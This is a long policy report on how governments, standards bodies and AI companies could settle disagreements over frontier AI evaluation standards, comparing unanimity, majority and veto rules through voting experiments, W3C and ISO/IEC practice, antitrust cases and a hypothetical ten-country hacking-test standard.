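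The results of other bargaining experiments are less clear. Hoffer and Niederjohn describe one from 2014 in which groups using majority rule were more likely to reach an outcome in which no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. In another, from 2000, groups chose their own rule, and unanimity brought them closer to the highest total payoff when their members' preferences were symmetric.

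Votes on a testing standard partly serve to combine information, since each institute may know something about a model that the others don't. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like task. They varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could talk before voting. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence.

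A juror can reasonably ignore a mild doubt when conviction has to be unanimous. The juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and their votes suggest that they have seen evidence of guilt. C might likewise keep quiet about a small flaw in a draft if the only way to object were to block the whole draft.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested a way around this problem. They ran 48 sessions of 18 participants each in Bonn. In each round, a computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar, and each member of a group of nine saw one ball from it. The members then voted on the jar's colour without talking. Blue stood for adopting a reform and red for keeping things as they were.

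Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine members voted for it. Under simple majority, the colour with more votes won. A third rule, majority with a veto, let members vote blue, vote red or veto blue, so they could vote against blue without blocking it.

Bouton and colleagues also varied how informative each ball was. In the first setting, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the second, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but only 30% of those in the red jar were red. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

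| Voting rule | 70% of balls match each jar | A red ball is strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

In the first setting, groups using unanimity made about three times as many mistakes as groups using the other rules, mostly by rejecting blue when it was correct. Majority with a veto did about as well as simple majority, because members rarely used the veto. If most objections to AI standards are mild doubts like these, groups that let a single objection block a draft will reject many good standards.

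The participants were mostly students who all wanted the right answer, and a mistake cost them little more than two euros in the rounds that counted. A computer carried out their decision, and they had no voters or companies at home to satisfy. They also couldn't talk to each other. Bouton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which discussion greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. The economist Timothy Feddersen, whose theory the jury experiments tested, similarly told Kellogg Insight that the rule doesn't matter if jurors talk before they decide and no private information remains.

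Governments often talk for months, but they keep some information secret and don't all want the same result. The experiments can therefore show how a rule affects people's willingness to reveal a doubt, but not how often governments hide decisive evidence or whether they would accept being outvoted.

### Outvoting the member who has seen the danger

Simple majority did badly in the second setting because the group should have chosen red if even one member saw a red ball, but the other eight members could easily outvote that member. A red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one, so even if the other eight had all seen blue balls, there was still about a 65% chance that the jar was red.

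Something similar could happen with an AI test if nine institutes found a draft method satisfactory, but a tenth knew from secret intelligence that the method misses a dangerous ability. The tenth would lose a vote nine to one, whereas a veto would let it stop the draft without revealing its source. That is a serious reason to keep some kind of veto, at least for standards that would replace a stronger test with a weaker one.

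But a veto protects the existing rules, which are not always safer. If the current test misses the dangerous ability and the tenth institute proposes a better test, any of the other nine could veto it. The participants in Bonn also knew exactly how much a red ball revealed, but governments would have to guess whether an objector had strong evidence, had weak evidence or was protecting a company.

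*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) recommends keeping the veto but also letting members vote against a proposal without blocking it, so that they save the veto for serious objections. The paper shows mathematically that this rule, a majority vote with a veto, is at least as good as unanimity when members share a goal but have different information.

One real-world example is the United Nations Security Council. The UN Charter appears to require the agreement of all five permanent members, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains. From 1946 to 1997, it passed 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without the explicit support of all five. Some of those might have failed if the permanent members had been forced to either support or block them. Allowing abstentions thus made decisions easier to reach while keeping the veto.

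Bouton and colleagues also suggest a version for groups that want to protect minorities of more than one member. A proposal would pass if a majority supported it and no more than a set number of members registered a strong objection. In a group of ten that set the number at two, C could object strongly to the 50-million-token clause but would need two allies to block it. The economists expect such rules to share the advantages of a majority rule with a veto, but have not proved it.

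### Who can afford to use a veto?

All these comparisons assume that a member with a veto is free to use it. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that this was often untrue in world trade negotiations. Every government could formally block a consensus, but the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda and used their economic power to close the final deals. Steinberg calls the system "organized hypocrisy" because it combined formal equality with very unequal influence.

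The talks that created the World Trade Organization in 1994 are Steinberg's clearest example. The United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and withdrew from the old trade agreement. Other countries could still reject the new package, but they would have lost the old agreement's guarantees of access to the two largest markets, and few could bear that loss. Steinberg also thinks that powerful governments found consensus useful because they learned from other members' objections what those members would accept.

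If Steinberg is right, the calculation at the start overstates the effect of a small country's veto. If C relies on A for early access to new models, it may never dare to use its right to block A's draft. Removing that right would then speed up agreement less than the fall from 65% to 7% suggests. A could still threaten to withhold the models after losing its formal veto.

Voting could also shift power towards small countries. In a group of ten, eight members without a major AI company could outvote the two that have one. If those two then left, the others would have the standard they wanted but might have few frontier models to test with it.

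## How do commercial settings differ?

If a country leaves an agreement over a token limit, the agreement no longer covers its companies' models. A company that leaves a standards body can do more than withdraw. It can join with like-minded companies and promote a rival standard through its own products.

Companies differ from governments in three other ways that matter here. Their customers, insurers and regulators can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. Competition law limits what they may agree with rivals. And they can sign a contract that forces a final decision, even if one of them has to sell its share of the business.

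### Leaving with a product, and without one

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web. In 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera, which all made web browsers, disagreed with W3C's plans for HTML, the language of web pages. They set up a separate group, WHATWG, and developed HTML there. Websites have to work in the browsers people use, so W3C could not ignore the rival version. In 2019 it agreed to leave the main HTML standard to WHATWG.

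A member without a product has much less leverage when it threatens to leave. In 2017 W3C was finishing Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets a browser play copy-protected films by communicating with decryption software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that companies would use the American law against breaking digital locks to sue researchers who looked for security flaws. It wanted members to sign a covenant promising not to sue them. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) reports that Hollywood's trade association and Netflix pushed strongly for the standard.

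Tim Berners-Lee, then W3C's Director, approved EME without the covenant on 6 July, according to InfoQ (2017). EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never asked its members about the covenant, so the Director could not properly overrule their objections. In the members' vote on the appeal, 108 supported the Director's decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained, according to W3C (2017). W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned.

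The same result would have failed an ISO/IEC ballot. Excluding abstentions, 65.5% of votes were in favour, just short of the required two-thirds, and 34.5% were negative, well above the limit of a quarter.

EFF's departure did not stop the standard, which the major browsers had already adopted. Its objections had some effect while it was a member. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C chief executive Jeff Jaffe credits the critics with improving the standard's security, privacy and accessibility, although they never got the covenant.

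### Who overrules objections at W3C now?

W3C no longer relies on one person to settle such disputes. It decided against appointing another Director because it doubted that it could find anyone capable and respected enough to hold that much power (W3C, 2023). A purely technical director would not have solved the problem, because formal objections are rarely only technical, and the staff lacked Berners-Lee's legitimacy.

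Instead, W3C set up a Council that combines its staff with two existing groups, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. W3C's guide describes how an objection reaches it:

1. The staff have 90 days to investigate the objection and look for a solution that nobody opposes.
2. If they fail, they write a report that sets out both sides and may recommend a decision. Anyone who finds the report unfair can add their own account.
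3. The Council looks for consensus and votes if it cannot find any.
4. It publishes its decision, its reasons and the names of the members who took part.

The chair can break a tied vote, and outvoted Council members may publish a minority opinion, according to W3C's template for Council reports.

Anyone who objects to a standard, for example because it is bad for privacy, has to explain why and supply evidence, because the Council does not want to spend time building their arguments for them. But if the Council sees some merit in an objection, it may investigate further.

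The Council can cancel a decision but can't replace it. If it had to rule on the 50-million-token clause, it could uphold the clause or send it back with advice, but it could not impose 26.25 million tokens as a midpoint between two countries' positions.

W3C's list of completed cases, as it stood in July 2026, shows ten since the Council formally took over.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Council overruled the objection | 5 |
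| Council upheld the objection | 1 |
| Potential members unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation | 3 |
| Council delegated the decision to the chief executive | 1 |

The staff settle some objections before they reach the Council, so these figures aren't evidence that the Council is biased against objectors. For example, Mozilla, Apple and Google objected to the plans for a group working on subtitles, and the group satisfied Google before a council had formed, according to W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023). That was one of five trial cases before the ten in the table.

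An objection can also lead to better rules even when it fails. In June 2026 the Council considered an objection to a specification for digital credentials that relied on part of an ISO/IEC standard. The dispute was about whether a web standard may depend on a document that is not free to read. The Council overruled the objection but asked for clearer guidance on how much justification such a reference needs (W3C, 2026).

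W3C's process includes several parts of the rule for agreeing without a veto: a search for consensus, published objections and a senior body, the Council, that can decide by vote. It doesn't include the duty to comply. W3C standards are voluntary, so a browser company that loses before the Council can leave the feature out.

### Packing a vote

The electrical wiring code at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) was also formally voluntary, but manufacturers could hardly treat it as optional. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, published the code, and many state and local governments routinely copied it into law. Testing laboratories normally refused to list products that did not meet the code, many inspectors and contractors avoided those products, and many insurers would not cover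 buildings that did not comply.

The code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, asked the association to approve plastic too. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel tubing, and other steel companies planned to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and attendance. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke against the proposal. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

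The association rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules, although they had circumvented them. Indian Head then sued under competition law. The jury accepted that Allied had broken no rule and had partly believed that plastic was unsafe. That concern had some scientific basis, because burning plastic tubing might release toxic fumes. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which US law triples to $11.4 million.

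Allied argued that it was in effect lobbying governments, which US competition law allows. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result, and it was not a legislature even though governments routinely copied its code. Allied also could not defend itself by saying it had followed the association's rules, because those rules did not stop interested companies from biasing the outcome.

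An AI company that paid for 230 new members to defeat a stricter hacking test would run a similar risk in the United States. Asking the American government to oppose the test in NAAIMES would probably be safer, because that is ordinary lobbying. The ruling also gives private standards bodies a reason to limit the power of a simple majority. The Court thought safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and set through a process that protects against bias.

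### What may rival AI companies agree?

Suppose A, B and C are now AI companies. If they agree to test models with 50 million tokens per attempt and publish the scores, customers can compare their products more easily. If they also agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level, they limit what they sell. The second agreement might make everyone safer, but it could also protect the three companies from a faster competitor.

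Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats sharing discrete information about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences as less risky for companies than discussing release dates, capabilities or the pace of development. It also lists technical standards among the more sensitive subjects, so calling an agreement an evaluation standard would not automatically make it lawful.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that the US law on cooperative research offers only partial protection. By November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) had reported a lawsuit alleging that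 leading developers had coordinated in this way.

American antitrust enforcers have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it could keep competitors out. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. OpenAI's policy chief said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

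Companies still lack detailed guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the two agencies were rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that the Chamber was still asking experts in mid-November whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

Countries A, B and C don't face this problem when they adopt a testing rule as governments. They could even require companies to delay a release, which the companies might not be allowed to arrange among themselves.

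### Contracts that end a deadlock

When two companies own a business jointly, neither can usually outvote the other. Their contract therefore often contains a deadlock clause. Suppose that companies A and C each own half of a firm that tests AI models, and its board can't agree on a token limit. A typical clause might work like this:

1. **Notice.** If the board fails to agree at two meetings, either owner can declare a deadlock.
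2. **Chief executives.** The heads of A and C have perhaps 30 days to settle it. They can trade the token limit against other business, much as central bank governors did with the Basel package.
3. **Casting vote or outside expert.** The chair may have an extra vote, or an expert may make a binding decision.
4. **Buy-out.** If the dispute continues, one owner buys the other's half.

A casting vote is quick, but it gives control to whichever company appoints the chair, so equal partners may rotate the chair or restrict the extra vote to minor matters. An expert is better suited to factual questions, such as whether the firm's software counted tokens correctly, but has no special authority to set the firm's priorities.

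In one version of the buy-out, known as Russian roulette, A names a price for half the firm. C then chooses whether to buy A's half or sell its own at that price. Suppose both think the whole firm is worth $100 million. If A names $40 million, C can buy A's half and gain $10 million. If A names $60 million, C can sell its own half and also gain $10 million. A therefore does best by naming the fair price of $50 million.

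This protection fails if C is short of money. If C can raise only $30 million, A can name a price of $31 million, and C has to sell a half worth $50 million. A rich partner might provoke a deadlock to get the business cheaply. In another version, both owners submit sealed bids and the higher bidder buys, but this also favours the owner with more cash.

Without a contract clause for breaking deadlocks, a company's owners may end up in court. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two co-founders could no longer run it together. One of them eventually bought out the other.

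Governments can copy the first three steps, but they have no equivalent of the buy-out. A business partner who sells can take the money and stop caring about the firm, but if A paid C to give up its seat on a testing body, C would still govern its own territory, its companies could still train dangerous models, and its people would still be exposed to those trained elsewhere. No court could force C to sell, either. A and B can pay C to accept their token limit, but C can still refuse.

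### Signing one chapter, or none

The European Union's AI Act makes companies responsible for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that gives companies one way to show they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories as of 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, confirms that it still had not done so a year later. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

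xAI's choice works like a reservation, since the company accepted part of a text and excluded the rest. But a treaty reservation changes what a state has to do, while xAI's partial signature changes only how it proves that it has done it. The law on transparency and copyright still applies. According to European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not adhere to the code must demonstrate compliance by other means.

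Staying out also has disadvantages. Signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* notes that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Governments could attach similar disadvantages to reservations about AI tests. For instance, if C kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens, it might have to show by another method that it could detect the same dangerous abilities.

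### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
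- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with any problems

The six companies also promised to meet regularly to discuss common standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord has no legal force. The same companies face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they break the EU's rules, according to *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026).

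| Company | EU code | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | All three chapters | Not signed |

The companies that did not sign the accord may not have been invited. Of the six that signed it, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration in November. Meta accepted the accord after refusing the EU code, which suggests that companies agree more easily when no regulator enforces the promise. The accord also requires much less detail than the code.

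NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not establish who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. One company's auditor could therefore test at 50 million tokens and another's at 2.5 million without either company breaking its promise. The regular meetings might produce a common limit, but the accord has no known rule for settling disagreements there. The meetings would also have to comply with competition law.

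### How do industry bodies decide?

Companies and evaluators can already write common tests through other bodies, though outsiders can learn little about how these bodies settle disputes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. A board drawn from member companies runs the forum, which does not appear to have published a voting rule. If its members act only when all agree, each has a veto in practice, whatever the formal rule.

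MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has a broader membership. In its working groups, companies and academics jointly develop benchmarks such as AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give dangerous answers. The groups aim for consensus, but outsiders can't easily tell what would happen if a company rejected the scoring of its own model.

The AI Evaluator Forum represents the organisations that do the testing. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and asks evaluators to disclose those conditions and any conflicts of interest. The Forum does not appear to have published its procedure for amending AEF-1 over a member's objection.

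### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Even without a vote, a company may be able to weaken a test it dislikes. Outside evaluators can test a model before its release only if the company gives them access, and the company also decides how long that access lasts.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives an example from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, so readers know that the test was shorter than the standard recommends. The disclosure resembles a recorded dissent, except that the evaluator is reporting conditions it could not change.

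Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies have all the bargaining power and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

More access can bring other conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. The evaluation nonprofit METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have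 close personal relationships with people at those companies.

These ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations, because the people who understand the most advanced models have often worked with the companies that build them. The ties don't show that any evaluator has softened a result, but an evaluator that expects to need permission again next year has a reason to accept a lower token limit or a shorter test.

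A regulator is in a stronger position. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

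## How would the rule work for a frontier AI evaluation standard?

No group of governments is known to have applied the whole rule to an AI testing standard, so the following example is hypothetical. Ten governments want a standard for testing how well AI agents can hack into computer networks. They include countries A, B and C, as well as D and E, whose companies build most of the leading models.

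The ten governments have promised in a founding treaty to apply every standard the group adopts, including any they dissent from. A non-voting chair decides whether they have reached consensus on each clause. If the chair finds no consensus, the clause goes to ten senior officials, one per government, who have 30 days to adopt a version by at least seven votes.

The treaty also sets a default for disputes about secrecy. If the officials don't decide in time, evaluators must share the disputed material with all ten governments but need not publish it. The governments chose this default because publishing a testing method can't be undone, whereas they can still publish a withheld one later.

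### From draft to deadlock

A's institute writes the first draft, and three governments object to parts of it. C opposes requiring at least five attempts per task, each with a limit of at least 50 million tokens. D and E oppose a duty to publish the full elicitation method, including prompts and code. D says criminals could use the method to get the same hacking skills out of the same models, but its evidence is classified. E's institute got some of its tools from a company that insists on confidentiality.

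The drafters try to satisfy C by requiring evaluators to report how many tasks an agent had completed after 2.5 million tokens. C replies that this differs from its old measurement, because an agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may explore more slowly at first than one that has only 2.5 million. Nobody in the group knows how large the effect is. The drafters also offer to delay publication by 90 days, but D and E refuse because many networks will still have the same weaknesses by then.

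The chair finds consensus on the effort clause, which nine governments accept. Eight favour the publication clause, but the chair considers D and E an important part of the interests concerned and refers the clause upward. C might reasonably complain about this, since D and E get a second hearing largely because of the companies they host.

A single vote on the whole text could have produced a worse result. Each disputed clause has at least eight supporters, but three governments each dislike something in the draft. If all three voted against it, the draft would fail under the ISO/IEC thresholds. A group that lets members dissent from single clauses should therefore also decide on each clause separately.

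The experts send the senior officials two alternatives to the default: publish everything, or let each evaluator choose what to share. Full publication gets six votes, one too few. Two governments whose experts had supported it vote against it, because they need D's help to test new models before release. The other option gets only four votes. After 30 days, the default takes effect.

### The adopted text and the dissent note

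| Clause | First draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Give the agent at least five attempts at each task, with a limit of at least 50 million tokens per attempt. | The same, but also report how many tasks the agent had completed after 2.5 million tokens. (C dissents.) |
| Publication | Publish the full elicitation method, including prompts, code and settings. | Give the full method to all members within 14 days of the test. Publish the settings and a general description of the tools. (Adopted by default.) |
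| Review | Review the standard within five years. | The standard expires after 12 months. Review the token limit after six months, or as soon as a model completes 90% of the tasks. |

C's note appears directly below the effort clause:

> Country C will apply this clause but disagrees with it. A score taken at 2.5 million tokens during a longer run may not match the score from a run limited to 2.5 million, because an agent may pace itself differently when its limit is higher. C proposes separate runs at the lower limit. Members should test five leading models on the same 70 tasks both ways. If the success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points for every model, C will withdraw this objection. Separately, C would rather keep its results comparable over time than measure the most a model can do.

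C chose 10 points because smaller differences could easily be luck. Each set of runs has 350 attempts, five at each of 70 tasks. If a model succeeds about half the time and the attempts are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between the two sets. The extra runs would cost at most about $3,700 for all five models, at the token price AISI reported.

D and E still have to give their prompts and code to each other and to eight governments that wanted to publish them, so they have not won an exemption. But they kept the method from the public without a veto, because the seven-vote threshold meant they needed only two allies.

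### Thirty-eight weeks of waiting

On an optimistic schedule, the ten governments need about 20 weeks: eight for drafting, four for comments, two for meetings, two for the dissent note and the options paper, and about four for the senior officials.

The ordinary ISO/IEC process takes longer. Members have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal, 8 to comment on a committee draft, 12 for the enquiry vote and 6 for the final vote. These periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for drafting or resolving comments. If a proposal had gone out on 1 April 2026 and the periods had run back to back, the final vote would have closed on 23 December.

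Companies released several generations of models in that time. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) covers Anthropic's releases in April and June, and the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* gives the September dates.

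| Release in 2026 | Where the draft would have been |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Vote on the proposal |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Vote on the proposal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, late June | Comments on the committee draft |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Enquiry vote |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Enquiry vote |

A committee that chose its token limit to suit Mythos Preview would have voted on that limit after Anthropic had replaced the model twice. The ten governments would have finished sooner, on 19 August, but that would also have been too late for the June releases.

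ISO/IEC committees can save time by shortening the vote on a proposal to eight weeks, skipping the committee draft if the experts already agree, and sometimes skipping the final vote. The minimum is then 20 weeks plus drafting. The 36-month limit on a project excludes time spent comparing test results between laboratories, so disputes like C's need not count toward it.

### Provisional standards and expiry dates

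For urgent needs, an ISO/IEC committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that requires only one eight-week ballot and a simple majority. If members had a draft ready on 1 April, they could have approved it by 27 May. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document or withdraw it.

The low threshold has a drawback. The rules allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a committee could publish one with a limit of 50 million tokens and another with 2.5 million. Scores produced under the two would not be comparable. A Technical Specification, meant for subjects that are still developing, needs a two-thirds majority, but the rules allow competing ones too.

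Full standards carry a "stability date", and users can expect the text to stay the same until then. For a first edition, the date can be up to five years away, but the committee may choose an earlier one and can decide to revise the standard at any time. Work on a revision can begin while the current version is still at its enquiry vote, so an AI committee could start on the next token limit before publishing the current one.

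An expiry date prevents members from relying on an outdated test, but it also means the standard lapses unless they renew it. If the ten governments need seven votes to renew their standard after 12 months, any four can end it by refusing. The governments could avoid this by keeping the old text in force for a few more months while senior officials choose a replacement. The early review is harder to manipulate because every institute can see when a model has completed 90% of the tasks.

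### Objections that rest on secret evidence

D cannot fully explain its objection to publishing the method, so the other governments can't tell whether D is protecting the public or its own companies. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

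Anthropic understood that the concern was a way to bypass the models' safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, it called the weaknesses minor and the order a misunderstanding. By the end of the month, it could also say that researchers at Amazon had found the bypass and that the government had lifted the restrictions. A dissent that D cannot explain today may therefore be easier to explain a few weeks later, so the note on that dissent should include a date for updating it.

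The ten governments could also appoint three reviewers with security clearance, who would read D's evidence and report only whether it supports the objection. This should work fairly well for E, whose company might agree to let a few people inspect its tools. It is less likely to work for D if the evidence would reveal an intelligence source, since even close allies keep some sources secret from one another.

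D might do better to produce new evidence that it can share. It could give the draft method to a few people with ordinary computer skills and measure whether it helps them get a model to do more hacking. If the method makes no difference, D's case is weak. If it helps a lot, D can show the result to the other governments without mentioning its intelligence.

The group will still be unable to check some secret objections. In those cases, it could allow one 30-day pause before any irreversible step, such as publication. Unlike a veto, the pause would end even if D had persuaded no one. C's objection to the effort clause doesn't require a pause, because members can repeat a test with a different limit.

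### Governments that control access to the models

Removing D's veto over the text does not give the others access to D's models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico. A US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

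Earlier that month, the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the restriction did not apply to every US model.

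The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models in October after lobbying by the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan said the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

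Even a friendly host can use up the time available for testing. Under a US executive order signed in June 2026, the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if their developers agree. If it let allies start only after all 30 days, they would have no time to test the model before release.

Several measures could make withholding less attractive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that companies would rather not provide access in many different ways or repeat tests that yield the same evidence. One shared test would save them trouble, so D's own companies might ask D to cooperate. D could also run the test at home in front of observers from two other members, so that the model would never leave the country.

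Members with large markets could ban the sale of a model until it had passed the common test. This would pressure D, but it might also delay useful products for those members' citizens. If D still refused, the others could test the model after release. They would then learn about a dangerous ability at the same time as everyone else, which is much less useful for preventing harm.

### Can China take part?

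China is not a member of NAAIMES, although its companies build some of the most capable models. The UK and US institutes could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 without China's membership, but they could not use a standard that covers only members' laboratories to check Chinese models before release.

Official talks between the United States and China show what the two governments can accept. In Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an AI dialogue but didn't formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In September they announced one that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

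*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither mentions a common test. The U.S. calls the subject "super intelligence", while China calls it "AI".

Since then, the talks have moved closer to the subject of testing. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military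 SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. A testing institute can't follow an unwritten understanding, even if such an understanding may calm a crisis.

The incident channel will need some technical agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. A hacking test measures much the same ability, so the two countries might start by comparing their methods for hacking tests.

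Mistrust limits such work. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, which China denied. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of that month's summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve.

Unofficial talks have produced more detail. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, who agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI after nearly two years of discussion. The practices include testing systems in conditions close to actual use and continuing to test them after deployment.

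Experts from rival countries can therefore agree on quite a lot, even about weapons. But they were not negotiating for their governments, and none of the 22 practices sets a number comparable to a token limit. They recommended that states publish "aspects of" their testing processes, which would satisfy both sides in the hypothetical dispute over elicitation. They left governments to consider which practices, if any, should become binding.

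China would have little reason to join the ten-country agreement on its current terms, because it would have to promise to apply standards that a group made up mostly of US allies could adopt over its objection. The United States would be just as reluctant to accept such terms in a group where China had many supporters. A rule without a veto probably suits governments that already trust one another, while the US–China talks will have to proceed by mutual consent.

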